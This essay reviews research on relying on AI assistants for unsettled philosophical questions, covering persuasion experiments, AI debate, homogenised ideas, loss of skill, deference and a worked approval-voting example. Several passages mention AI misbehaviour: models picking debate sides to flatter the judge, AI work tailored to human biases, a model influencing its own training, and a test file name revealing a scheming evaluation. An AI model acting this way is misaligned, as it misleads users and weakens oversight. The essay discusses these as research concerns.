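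The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. This fits earlier work, summarised in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which found that how many facts a message contained mattered more than whether it was tailored to the individual, although findings on tailoring are mixed.

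Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false. This part of the evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't randomly assign true and false claims.

Persuasiveness is a particular problem for conceptual questions because readers often have no way to test an answer except by whether it convinces them. Suppose a reader is 50% confident in a position, and an adviser convinces readers of true positions 50% of the time and of false ones 20% of the time. If the adviser convinces the reader, the probability that the position is true rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. A more persuasive adviser might succeed 80% of the time with true positions and 70% with false ones. Being convinced would then raise the probability only to 53%, though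 the reader might feel just as sure.

In the experiments, the AI had instructions to persuade, whereas a philosopher usually asks an assistant to weigh the arguments. The participants were also members of the public who had little time to think. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue but did not disappear. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered a follow-up survey. The effect might last longer for someone who talks to an assistant about the same question every week.

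Limiting the AI to shorter, slower messages was a partial countermeasure that reduced its effect by 4.2 points. But the limits also reduced how much participants felt they had learned, and a less persuasive AI isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Two AIs arguing before a human judge

One way to make persuasion lead people to more accurate judgements is to have a second AI argue the other side. Researchers call this debate, and its central assumption is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

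*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared AI debate with advice from a single AI. Its 68 participants, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical, judged whether claims about the disease were true, both before and after three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions. The AIs could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Among participants with mainstream views, debate turned a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% for the single adviser.

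*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 507 participants on little-known scientific topics. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only moderately above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy did not improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

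Combining people's judgements after the debate worked better. When votes counted in proportion to voters' confidence, groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. When AI models replaced the human judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

These gains may not carry over to conceptual questions, for several reasons. In both studies, one of two statements was true, and the AI defending it could point to facts that the judge didn't know. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information. Two philosophers who disagree about approval voting usually know the same facts, and both can argue honestly. The right answer may also be one that neither side defends. For example, if both debaters assume that honest voting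 matters, the judge may never think to ask why it does.

An earlier paper by the same team, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), tested debate on questions without correct answers. It used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions on which four models had given consistent answers. The researchers described to each model a judge whose outlook was opposite to the model's, then let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that matched the judge's outlook, so a user who wants a real disagreement should assign the sides. When the models took turns, the second speaker had an advantage, which researchers can avoid by having both sides submit their arguments at the same time.

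The models persuaded AI judges more often when defending the view they had originally held, but another AI rated their arguments against that view as higher in quality. No human judged these debates, so the results can't show whether debate improves people's conclusions on such questions. A more modest test would be whether debate helps philosophers find critiques that experts rate as central and strong.

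### Homogenisation

AI can make a group's ideas more alike even if it helps each member. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from an AI. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, but the stories were also more like one another. Doshi and Hauser published the result in 2024, so the models are old, but the reason for it, that different people get similar suggestions from the same model, could still apply.

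An invented example shows how strong this can be. Suppose there are twenty equally good objections to a position and each philosopher, working alone, picks one at random. Two philosophers pick the same one 5% of the time. Now suppose that they both ask a model that suggests its favourite half of the time and otherwise picks at random from the other nineteen. They get the same objection with probability

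0.5² + 19 × (0.5/19)² ≈ 0.26

Neither philosopher could notice this from their own conversation. The favourite objection might be better than one they would have found alone, but a journal that received both papers would get the same objection twice.

Studies of ideas and essays have found similar results. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that people who used ChatGPT in one experiment each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike. In an experiment by Padmakumar and He, people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with a model trained on human feedback. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports that essays written with the feedback-trained model were less diverse than those written with the base model, which suggests that post-training adds to the loss of diversity. The AI agent in Si and colleagues' study of research ideas also repeated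 itself.

The bot that added new arguments to group discussions about healthcare could still have made the groups more alike if it raised the same points in every group.

Changing the prompt or the model seems to help only partly. In *IDEAFix* (2026), certain briefs, keywords and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still converged on similar solutions. A philosopher who asks three assistants for objections may therefore get far fewer than three times as many distinct objections as one assistant would give.

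The more promising countermeasure is to think about the question before consulting a model. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites two studies in which people kept more of their original ideas if they worked alone before using a model. In the invented example, each philosopher would write down an objection before seeing the model's. However, the studies concern creative ideas, and people who keep more of their ideas don't necessarily keep the good ones.

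### Loss of skill and effort

Working out an objection without an assistant is practice for judging the next one. If an assistant does it every time, people may put in less effort now and, as a separate effect, be less able to do it later. A philosopher can save effort by letting an assistant format references without losing anything important, but may lose the skill needed to check the assistant if they stop testing definitions themselves.

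To measure a loss of skill, experimenters must test people without the AI after they have used it. Part of Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion study comes close to such a test. After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what it would have said at any point. They then argued unaided with new participants, with copying and pasting disabled.

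The debaters' messages became 19% longer and contained 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they were not clearly more persuasive (estimated gain 1.0 point, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The debaters picked up some of the AI's habits without much benefit, and showed no sign of losing their own ability. However, there was no comparison group of debaters who returned without coaching, and eight hours of deliberate practice is very different from months of handing work over to an AI. The debaters also had nearly nine years of competitive experience on average, so the result is weak evidence about students who are still learning to argue.

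*Thinking About Thinking With Machines That Think* examined whether people still exercise their own judgement when they use AI throughout a task. Seven neuroscience PhD students recorded their intentions, then wrote essays with AI at every stage. The researchers later compared each student's work with the model's best output from the same starting point. They found differences in how the students had narrowed down the options and committed to positions, and attributed these to individual judgement.

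The record of intentions is useful because people easily forget what they thought before they read an AI's answer. Without it, a philosopher could mistake the model's position for one they had held all along. But seven students are too few to support general conclusions. The study compared their work only with the model's output, so it can't show whether the students would have written better essays alone, or whether they could reason as well afterwards without the AI.

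A stronger study would randomly assign philosophy students to use an assistant or work alone for a term, then have everyone write critiques of new positions without AI. Experts could rate the critiques without knowing who had used the assistant. Some of the students using the assistant could write down their own objections before opening it. This seems to preserve original ideas, and the study would test whether it also preserves skill.

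## Arguments about depending on AI for unsettled questions

Experiments can show that an assistant changes people's conclusions, but not whether people should rely on one for an unsettled question. The arguments on both sides are also conceptual, so assessing them means examining their premises and the best replies to them.

### Deference without a track record

A simple argument against deference, or taking an AI's word for a conclusion, goes like this:

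1. Deferring to an adviser is reasonable only if there is good evidence that the adviser's answers tend to be right.
2. For most experts, the evidence is a record of past answers that later proved right.
3. On conceptual questions, nobody finds out which answers were right.
4. So nobody has such evidence about an AI, and deferring to it is unreasonable.

People who follow a weather forecast without understanding meteorology rely on the forecaster's track record. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith notes that even futurism can have a track record, because people can grade old forecasts. Philosophers, especially in ethics, never get that kind of feedback. They sometimes converge on a view, but their agreement doesn't establish that the view is right.

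Premise 3 may be slightly too strong. A commenter under the philosopher Dan Kaufman's *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* pointed out that philosophers once debated whether matter is made of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning. These questions have since moved into science. Philosophy therefore looks less successful than it is, because it loses the questions on which people make the most progress. But a track record on questions like whether atoms exist is little help in deciding whom to trust on questions about fairness.

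Human philosophers have no track record either, as the usual reply points out, but people have other evidence about them. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. Someone can evaluate a string theory textbook by trying to understand its claims, or by looking at the professors' reputation and the peer review. A colleague's sincere effort to get things right is also evidence about the process, and it is harder to be confident that an AI is making such an effort.

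The two kinds of evidence are connected. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented such a story. If the suspect could have, the detail would be only weak evidence for the alibi. Readers of philosophy similarly take a subtle, well-organised paper as a sign that its author thought hard about the subject. That inference is much weaker when the author is an AI that can write such a paper for any conclusion.

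A better reply is that readers don't need to defer, because they can assess the arguments one by one. Cooper and colleagues' raters largely agreed about arguments even where they disagreed about conclusions. If a philosopher works through the objection to the definition of an honest ballot and finds that it succeeds, it doesn't matter who produced the objection.

Researchers could also build a partial track record. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI help lets those people find them. The experimenters would know the right answers because they planted the mistakes. A good result still wouldn't show how well AI help works on mistakes that able philosophers make sincerely, which may be harder to spot.

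### When there is too much to read

Assessing arguments one by one takes time. Suppose an assistant produces an argument with 200 steps, all of them necessary, and a reader can check only 20, chosen at random. If exactly one step is bad, the reader has a 10% chance of finding it. If the reader initially thought it 50% likely that there was such a step, finding nothing wrong should lower that estimate only to 47%.

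Sampling works better for separate arguments. If an assistant lists 200 objections to a position and 15 of 20 randomly chosen ones are good, about three quarters of the list is probably good. But the reader still doesn't know how many objections repeat one another, or whether a decisive one is among the 180 they haven't read.

When an AI picks out the most important items, people still have to trust its judgement of what matters. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about the evidence that an AI system is safe, though they note that the selection makes the evidence easier to combine. They also suggest having an AI condense a body of research into a few new pieces of work. These would be scored on how well a second AI could predict the conclusions of the whole body from them alone. This would reduce the reading, but a faithful condensation of mistaken research would also score well.

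When an argument has many steps, it may help more to have a second AI attack it and direct the reader to the weakest step. However, a commenter under Carlsmith's earlier essay noted that they can usually verify a model's claim that an analysis is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing.

Reviewers may also miss mistakes they don't think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few human researchers would do this, so few reviewers would check for it. Some future arguments may rely on concepts that people can't understand.

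So the reply holds for arguments that a reader can work through in full, and it partly holds when the reader checks a random sample of separate arguments. It fails for long chains of reasoning and for the overall weighing of a large body of arguments. In those two cases, a reader who accepts the conclusion is deferring to the AI, even if they have checked twenty steps.

### Illusions of understanding

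Readers who do get through everything may still think they have understood more than they have. In a 2024 *Nature* article, "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research", the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned of three such illusions. Scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand something that AI has helped them explain or predict. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis, but only explore those that suit the tools. And they may think the tools are neutral, although the data and the developers' choices reflect particular points of view.

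A philosopher working on approval voting could be misled in all three ways. After reading an assistant's clear explanation of strategic voting, they might think they understand it but be unable to say what changes when a fourth candidate enters. They might think a reading list covers the debate when it omits everyone who thinks fairness has little to do with ballots. They might also mistake an even-handed tone for a fair selection of arguments.

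The argument about depth has two main premises. The first is that people take an explanation being easy to follow as a sign that they understand it. The second is that AI explanations are easy to follow whether or not the reader could reconstruct them. Philosophers are especially vulnerable to this illusion of understanding because they have no experiments whose failure would reveal the mistake.

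An explanation that is easy to follow can make readers think they understand a subject better than they do. Good textbooks carry the same risk, which teachers address by setting exercises. A philosopher using an AI assistant can similarly close the chat, write out the argument from memory and apply it to a new case. Such exercises are a good remedy for this illusion of depth, but they won't reveal a hypothesis that nobody has mentioned.

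### Why faster research may be less thorough

AI could make research shallower even if nobody had any illusions. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), a group of four that includes Crockett, model this effect mathematically in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*. They deliberately assume the best about language models: that they save time, add no errors and cost almost nothing. They also assume that time is the only scarce resource and that journals and universities don't change their rules.

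In the model, a researcher first spends a time *s* finding out a project's potential value, *v*. The researcher then either drops the project or develops it. Developing it takes a time *a* for required work, such as figures and formatting, and a time *b* for optional improvements, such as ruling out plausible counterexamples. The benefit is *v* × *z*(*b*), where *z*(*b*) is the share of the potential value that the researcher realises. As *b* increases, *z*(*b*) rises from 0 towards 1, more and more slowly.

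Researchers choose which projects to develop, and for how long, so as to maximise

*λ* = average benefit per project / average time per project

Both averages include the projects they drop. *λ* is also the opportunity cost of time, since a researcher who spends another week on one paper gives up what they would have achieved in an average week. The best moment to stop is therefore when further improvement brings in benefit only at the rate *λ*:

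*v* × *z*′(*b*) = *λ*

Here *z*′(*b*) is the rate at which *z* is still rising. If AI shortens *s* or *a*, researchers get through projects faster, so *λ* rises. The main result is that they then stop earlier on every paper they develop, because their time has become more valuable elsewhere.

How AI affects which projects researchers publish depends on what it speeds up. If it shortens discovery, researchers drop more projects because starting again is easier. They publish projects that would not have been worth finishing before if AI shortens the required work instead.

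The main result reverses if AI speeds up the optional improvements. *λ* still rises, but each week of improvement achieves so much more that researchers make every paper they develop more thorough.

An invented example illustrates both cases. Suppose that all projects are equally valuable, that researchers develop all of them, and that *z*(*b*) = *b*/(*b* + 4), with time in weeks. The best choice is then *b* = 2√(*s* + *a*). If AI makes improvements four times as fast, *z*(*b*) becomes *b*/(*b* + 1) and the best choice is *b* = √(*s* + *a*).

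| | *s* + *a* | *b* | Share of potential value | Papers in 120 weeks | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9 | 6 | 60% | 8 | 4.8 |
| AI shortens *s* + *a* | 4 | 4 | 50% | 15 | 7.5 |
| AI speeds up improvements | 9 | 3 | 75% | 10 | 7.5 |

The total value, counted in fully developed papers, rises in both AI cases. It also rises in the general model, because *λ* always goes up. By the model's standard, writing more papers less thoroughly is therefore an improvement. The pressure to be less thorough is also weak in this example. A researcher who kept spending six weeks on improvements after *s* + *a* fell to four would write 12 papers at 60%, for a total of 7.2, only 4% below the maximum.

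Any overall harm has to come from something the model leaves out. One omission is the strain on peer review, which Duede and colleagues mention, since referees would have to read 15 papers instead of 8. The relationship between the time spent on a paper and its value may also be different in philosophy. A paper whose author stopped just before finding the fatal counterexample is worth less than half as much as a finished one, and may be worth nothing.

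Duede and colleagues conclude that AI impels researchers "to do more, less well—rather than the same amount, better". This is too general, given their own result about optional improvements. Whether it holds for philosophy depends on what assistants are good at. At present they seem more reliable at drafting and formatting than at finding valid counterexamples, which suggests papers will be less thorough, but this could change. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who cares about only one question, since they have no other project to use the saved time for.

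### Errors that everyone shares

Researchers catch many of each other's mistakes because they make different ones. Suppose five people read a paper with one flaw, and each has a 40% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it about 1% of the time. Now suppose they all rely on an assistant that misses only 20% of flaws, but misses the same ones no matter who asks. Each reader is less likely to miss the flaw, but all five miss it together 20% of the time. They may also take their agreement as confirmation that the paper is sound.

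This argument from correlated error assumes that most researchers consult the same few models, that those models tend to make the same mistakes, and that researchers rely on them instead of checking independently. Without the third assumption, the problem largely disappears. If the five people each read the paper on their own and then also ask the assistant, all five miss the flaw only about 0.2% of the time, provided the assistant's mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

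Bowkis and colleagues list several reasons to expect correlated mistakes from AI agents. The agents may share weights and training data, and those trained with the same automated judge inherit its biases. The dependence can be hard to see, because several papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. It can also change suddenly. For example, ten safety results might all assume that a model can't influence its own training, and all of them would fail if the next model learned to do so.

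Training for alignment might give different AI assistants the same bias. According to the forum post *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a philosophically competent AI should be very uncertain about morality, and so might not simply serve human interests. Training it to serve them could therefore suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning. If several companies trained their models this way, their assistants might all be reluctant to take the same unwelcome conclusion seriously. This is speculation, and Cooper and colleagues' ranking of models gave it no support.

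People share biases too. Philosophers read the same classics and follow fashions, and a graduate student can't easily get a second opinion from one educated in a different period. A model's bias is also easier to study than a profession's. Experimenters can ask a model a thousand versions of the same question, and developers can retrain it. This is a good reply for biases that somebody already suspects, but to discover the others, a field needs some people who form their views without consulting the popular models.

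### Mistakes that people can't undo

Most philosophical mistakes don't end in disaster. Carlsmith gives examples from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person, and notes that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and life goes on. Some of these mistakes are costly, but people can keep arguing and change course later. His essay on automating alignment research is about a case where they may not be able to:

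1. Before people use a very capable AI, they need an argument that it won't cause a catastrophe.
2. Part of this argument is conceptual, since nobody can safely test beforehand what the AI would do in every situation that matters.
3. People are poor at evaluating conceptual work, and an AI may learn to produce work that appeals to their biases.
4. If the argument is wrong, they may not get a second chance.

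Mistakes are easier to recover from in research that makes AI more capable than in alignment research. If a mistake ruins a training run, the company can try again. One commenter added that capability research ultimately has objective measures, such as revenue, whereas only fallible human judgement can establish that an AI is aligned. Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed, and thought it very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate.

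Another commenter explained why conceptual mistakes can last so long. In biology, a few people may see the answer early and then gather evidence until the others have to accept it. Philosophers usually can't settle disputes with evidence, so bad ideas survive, and their supporters can rise in the profession and hire one another.

Carlsmith is nonetheless cautiously hopeful, because the AI doing the research would only need to match the best human experts, and people agree more about what counts as good philosophical work than about the answers. He also expects that researchers can build such an AI mainly through experiments, without major, untestable conceptual advances. Once AI could do the experimental work, people could use it to find out which ways of checking conceptual work are reliable. Companies have commercial reasons to solve similar problems in fields such as biology, though he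 warns they might solve them too late.

The weak point is generalizing from questions with known answers to questions without them. A way of checking arguments might do well on planted mistakes and recent physics results but fail on a new theory of agency. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing methods for supervising AI also lack a satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence, which is needed to judge whether a system is safe.

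Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about decision theory and AI safety, bases a broader worry in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) on the premise that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, also covers whether the wisdom of AI systems must lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. If it does, people may trust an assistant's philosophy too much because they have seen it write good code.

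Carlsmith agrees that such questions matter, but doesn't think people have to answer them now, or even know how they eventually will. In his view, they only need to take the next few steps well. He makes an exception for manipulation. An advanced AI will constantly have to decide which ways of influencing people are acceptable, including ways that people don't understand. If it gets this wrong, it may damage the judgement people would need to notice the mistake.

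Dai has also argued that progress on some safety problems can make others more dangerous. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily see it, and illegible if it is obscure or in a common blind spot. In his view, leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, so solving legible problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for illegible ones. He concludes that making illegible problems legible is more valuable than solving problems that are already legible.

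Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders would deploy AI despite the problems they can see, solving those problems doesn't speed up deployment. Dai also reports a reply from Paul Christiano, who argued that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem to learn what they need to solve a hidden one.

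The argument is stronger when the person deciding does respond to visible problems, as a careful philosopher would. Someone might ask an assistant for objections to a paper, answer them all and then submit it. They have dealt with the visible problems, but without the list they might have waited another month and noticed that the paper was about the wrong question.

### Whether the work has to be one's own

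The arguments so far have been about whether relying on AI leads to error, but some philosophers would object to it even if it led to better papers. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues the opposite in *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?* He reasons that scholarly work is valuable and better work is more valuable. If AI would improve a paper without substantial drawbacks, a scholar who refuses to use it is knowingly doing worse work, like someone who chooses the second-best statistical test. Bloom concludes that refusing because AI feels inauthentic, or because the work would be less fun, is bad scholarship.

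Bloom's conclusion is conditional, and he thinks AI may not be good enough yet. He took all of a human colleague's advice on his own post but ignored most of ChatGPT's. He says scholars have good reason to avoid AI if they believe it makes papers worse, relies on cruel labour practices or weakens people's thinking. He also says that students shouldn't have it write their essays, which are meant to assess them, and that authors who use AI should say so.

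Bloom's standard for a better paper is a blind comparison by experts. This is reasonable, but Si and colleagues' reviewers preferred AI research ideas as written, but no longer did after other researchers had tried them. A scholar could follow Bloom's advice and end up with papers that are better only at first reading.

Bloom quotes a philosopher who compares using AI in a paper to looking up the answer to the day's Wordle, a word puzzle. Bloom replies that serious scholars have to give up certain pleasures, as a cancer researcher would. That is a good answer if the philosopher only wants to have fun, but it doesn't answer one of Bloom's readers, who wants to develop their own point of view and won't outsource their thinking "even if the subcontractor is better at it than I am".

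Kaufman offers a more ambitious defence of doing the work oneself:

1. Philosophers have disagreed credibly about every significant question for millennia, and theories return long after their supposed refutation.
2. So philosophy's value can't lie in a growing pile of truths.
3. It lies instead in philosophers' distinctive voices and perspectives, and in the exchanges between them.
4. Software that lacks human feelings and perceptions can't supply these, so it matters where philosophical ideas come from.

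The point about questions that moved into science counts against the first premise. Even if that premise were true, the second wouldn't follow, because philosophers can learn which arguments fail without agreeing on which theory is true. The commenter A. B. Jimenez-Cordero gives the example of behaviourism, the view that mental states are just patterns of behaviour. Philosophers know it has trouble with Hilary Putnam's "super-Spartans", imaginary people who feel pain but never show it. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at mapping such problems, because much of the work is trying one objection or variant after another.

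Another commenter asked what makes Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room*, a book about free will, valuable. If its value lies mostly in its influence on readers, most of whom never met Dennett, then an equally good text by an AI could have much of that value. But if its value lies in the process by which Dennett came to write it, an AI can't do philosophy, however good its texts are. The commenter thought current systems definitely couldn't write a book that good.

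Both kinds of value seem real, and people have different reasons for asking philosophical questions. A club that has to choose a voting method needs the best arguments, whoever finds them. Somebody who wants to understand why fairness matters to them can't have an assistant understand it for them. One of Kaufman's commenters argued that even if philosophy did aim at truths, the value of working something out oneself could outweigh the time AI saves. Bloom could accept this as a drawback, but he doesn't seem to count it among the substantial ones.

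A reader of Bloom's distinguishes between using a forklift, when the goal is to move the load, and lifting weights, when the goal is to get stronger. Bloom compares students to people lifting weights and scholars to people using a forklift. But philosophers also need to be able to judge future arguments, so their goal is never only to finish the work at hand.

A narrower objection is that philosophy relies on its own history. In *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (News For Wombats, 2026), the philosopher P. D. Magnus points out that philosophers try to understand the Cartesian position by reading what Descartes wrote. Thomas Kuhn thought this concern for primary sources separates philosophers from scientists. Language models reflect their training text as a whole and aren't designed to be faithful to exact wording. Magnus concludes that philosophy written by and for language models would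 lose its history and no longer be philosophy.

He allows that there may be a way around the problem, and a partial one already exists for checking wording. Assistants can search the original text and return the passage, as Butterfill's does, and the philosopher can compare it with the book. Errors of interpretation are harder to catch this way. If most commentators have misread a sentence in Descartes, a model trained on their work will probably misread it too, even when given the sentence. The objection is therefore a good reason to read the source oneself, but it matters little for questions such as whether approval voting is fair, where the exact words of an old text are rarely important.

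### The argument from scale

The most hopeful argument is that AI agents can work across more philosophical debates than one person can. Strohmaier observes that questions in different areas of philosophy depend on one another. For example, answering a question in metaphysics may require views about meaning, knowledge and even physics, and few people know all of these debates well. AI agents can search every debate for relevant claims, turn published theories into formal ones and use software to look for counterexamples. More computing power lets them examine more cases, so he expects philosophy to become "capital-intensive", with much of the research depending on expensive computation.

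He assumes only the technology that leading AI companies already have, and cites mathematical successes such as the disproof of a long-standing conjecture in geometry. Writing and testing many formal versions of a theory doesn't require elegant prose or deep originality. His argument is therefore more modest than a prediction that AI will soon write great philosophy.

It does require a way to verify the results, so he considers decision theory, formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief) and axiomatic metaphysics among the most promising areas. The question about honest ballots shows what software could do in these areas. Suppose a philosopher claims that approval voting never forces an honest voter to choose strategically, and formalises this as "every voter has exactly one honest ballot". A program would immediately refute the formal claim with the earlier case of a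 voter who has two. But if the philosopher had formalised it as the earlier theorem about honest ballots, the program would have found no counterexample, even though the theorem leaves out the original worry.

The connections between areas can also spread mistakes. If a conclusion in metaphysics depends on ten judgements from other areas, each 90% likely to be right and independent of the rest, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. An AI system might find all ten connections, including some that a person who knows only three of the areas well might miss, but it could still get one of the judgements wrong, and few readers would know enough to tell which.

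Strohmaier hopes that AI can show which positions hold up, but for questions without determinate conclusions, that still depends on how people choose to weigh the considerations. Repeating the search with different weights would at least show whether the conclusion changes. If it does, more computing power won't settle the question, though it may show people exactly what they disagree about.

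## A working procedure, step by step, on one example

Suppose a philosopher wants to use an AI assistant to help work out whether approval voting frees voters from strategic voting. The table gives a procedure, with a rough guess at how long each step takes. The philosopher and their confidence figures are invented, but the papers, the main objection and its ratings are real.

| Step | Time | Support |
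|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down a view and a confidence | 10 minutes | Experiments on creative ideas |
| 2. Ask for the literature and open the sources | 2 hours | Practitioners' reports |
| 3. Ask for objections without revealing a side | 15 minutes | Experiments on models |
| 4. Have a fresh session attack the best objection | 20 minutes | Reports from mathematics, experiments on factual questions |
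| 5. Rate what remains | 30 minutes | A test of agreement among expert raters |
| 6. Check the checkable parts | 1 hour | Reports from mathematics |
| 7. Revise the view | 30 minutes | Reasoning alone |
| 8. Record what changed it | 10 minutes | Reasoning, plus one study of seven students |
| 9. Show the result to a human critic | 1 hour, plus the critic's time | Raters' discussions, philosophers' reports |

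Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole. At Gap Inc., the pairs who had to follow an untested protocol got lower scores than those who worked as they liked, so people can drop a step that doesn't help them.

### Writing down a view

The philosopher writes, "I am 70% confident that approval voting frees voters from strategic voting. Nobody has to abandon a favourite to stop a candidate they hate, because they can also tick a second candidate." They add that a realistic case where a voter has to work out how others will vote would change their mind.

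This step is based on experiments in which people who worked alone before using a model kept more of their own ideas. Nobody tested whether they also judged arguments better.

### Opening the sources

Next, the philosopher asks the assistant for papers on both sides and for the passage in which each paper states its main result. Brams and Fishburn, in *Approval Voting* (1978), call the method the "most strategyproof" of all single-ballot systems in which voters don't rank the candidates. In a summary, the assistant could easily shorten this to "approval voting is strategyproof", which is false for many voters.

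Brams and Fishburn call a ballot admissible if no other permitted ballot is at least as good for the voter in every situation and better in some. A system is strategyproof for a voter who has exactly one admissible ballot. Under approval voting, the admissible ballots are those that tick all the voter's favourites and none of the candidates they like least. Someone who sorts the candidates into two groups, good and bad, has one such ballot. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C has two, since they can tick A alone or A and B. Brams and Fishburn prove that no system of this kind is strategyproof for a voter with three or more levels of preference.

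In *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, Niemi (1984) calls the assumption of two groups contrived and unlikely. He argues that having several honest ballots "almost begs voters to behave strategically". The main objection to the philosopher's view was therefore published more than forty years ago.

The search will also turn up campaign material. FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* reports that a book by Nicolaus Tideman ranked approval voting last among 25 systems for resistance to strategic voting. Brams and Fishburn rank it first, but by a different standard and among fewer systems. Before repeating either ranking, the philosopher should find out how its author measured resistance to strategy.

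### Objections and replies

The philosopher opens a new conversation with memory switched off and asks for the strongest arguments for and against the claim, each with a specific case. They don't mention their own view or the 70%. Experimenters have shown that models often change their verdicts to suit the user, though mostly on everyday moral questions and trivial choices. Nobody seems to have measured whether hiding one's view produces better philosophical objections.

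Suppose the best objection is the familiar one in Cooper and colleagues' dataset. Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C, but she should tick only A if she expects C to lose and fears that B will beat A. According to the critique, such situations are common, and approval voting penalises people who are bad at strategy or dislike it.

The philosopher gives this objection to a fresh session, preferably with another company's model, and asks it either to refute the objection or to say that it succeeds. The session might offer three replies:

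- Ticking only A is honest too, so approval voting never asks Alice to lie.
- Such situations are rare.
- Almost every voting method sometimes rewards strategy.

The reply about honesty is correct, but Alice still has to choose between two honest ballots. The claim about rarity is empirical and can wait for the checking step. The point about other methods may help show that approval voting is no worse than them, but it doesn't show that approval voting frees anyone from strategy.

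The evidence for using a second session is mixed. Debates between AIs helped people judge factual claims, and in mathematics a second model found real errors but also reported errors that weren't there. One round of criticism is probably enough, because each further round produces more text to check.

### Rating the objection

Rating the objection makes the philosopher separate what it attacks from how well it succeeds. They should rate it as written, because a reader who knows a better version of the objection can easily give the model credit for that version. Cooper and colleagues found that models sometimes seemed to make a correct point "by accident" and then showed that they hadn't understood it.

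Some of Cooper and colleagues' other rules also help here. An objection gets little credit for merely calling a claim unjustified, or for a point that anyone defending the position would obviously have considered. It loses some strength if a small, obvious change to the position would avoid it, but not just because the rater already knew it.

Here are the four experts' ratings of the objection about Alice:

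| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden give very different pairs of scores, but the two pairs have almost the same product. Across all four raters, strength varies by 0.39, the product by 0.13, and the overall rating by 0.08. Oesterheld's overall rating is 0.08 above his product, an adjustment the rubric allows. The raters largely agree that the objection removes about 30% of the position's support.

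The philosopher shouldn't copy that figure, because the raters were judging a broader position. That position also rests on approval voting being simple and preventing similar candidates from splitting the vote, and the objection doesn't affect those advantages. The philosopher's claim is only about strategy, so the objection's centrality to it is about 1. If Alice's case holds up, the objection removes nearly all of the claim's support.

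### Checking what can be checked

We can check whether Alice's best ballot depends on other people's votes. Before she votes, each of the three candidates is either level with the leader, one vote behind or out of reach, and at least one is in the lead. That makes 3³ − 2³ = 19 possible situations. In *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*, Endriss used a program to list the outcome of every ballot in each situation.

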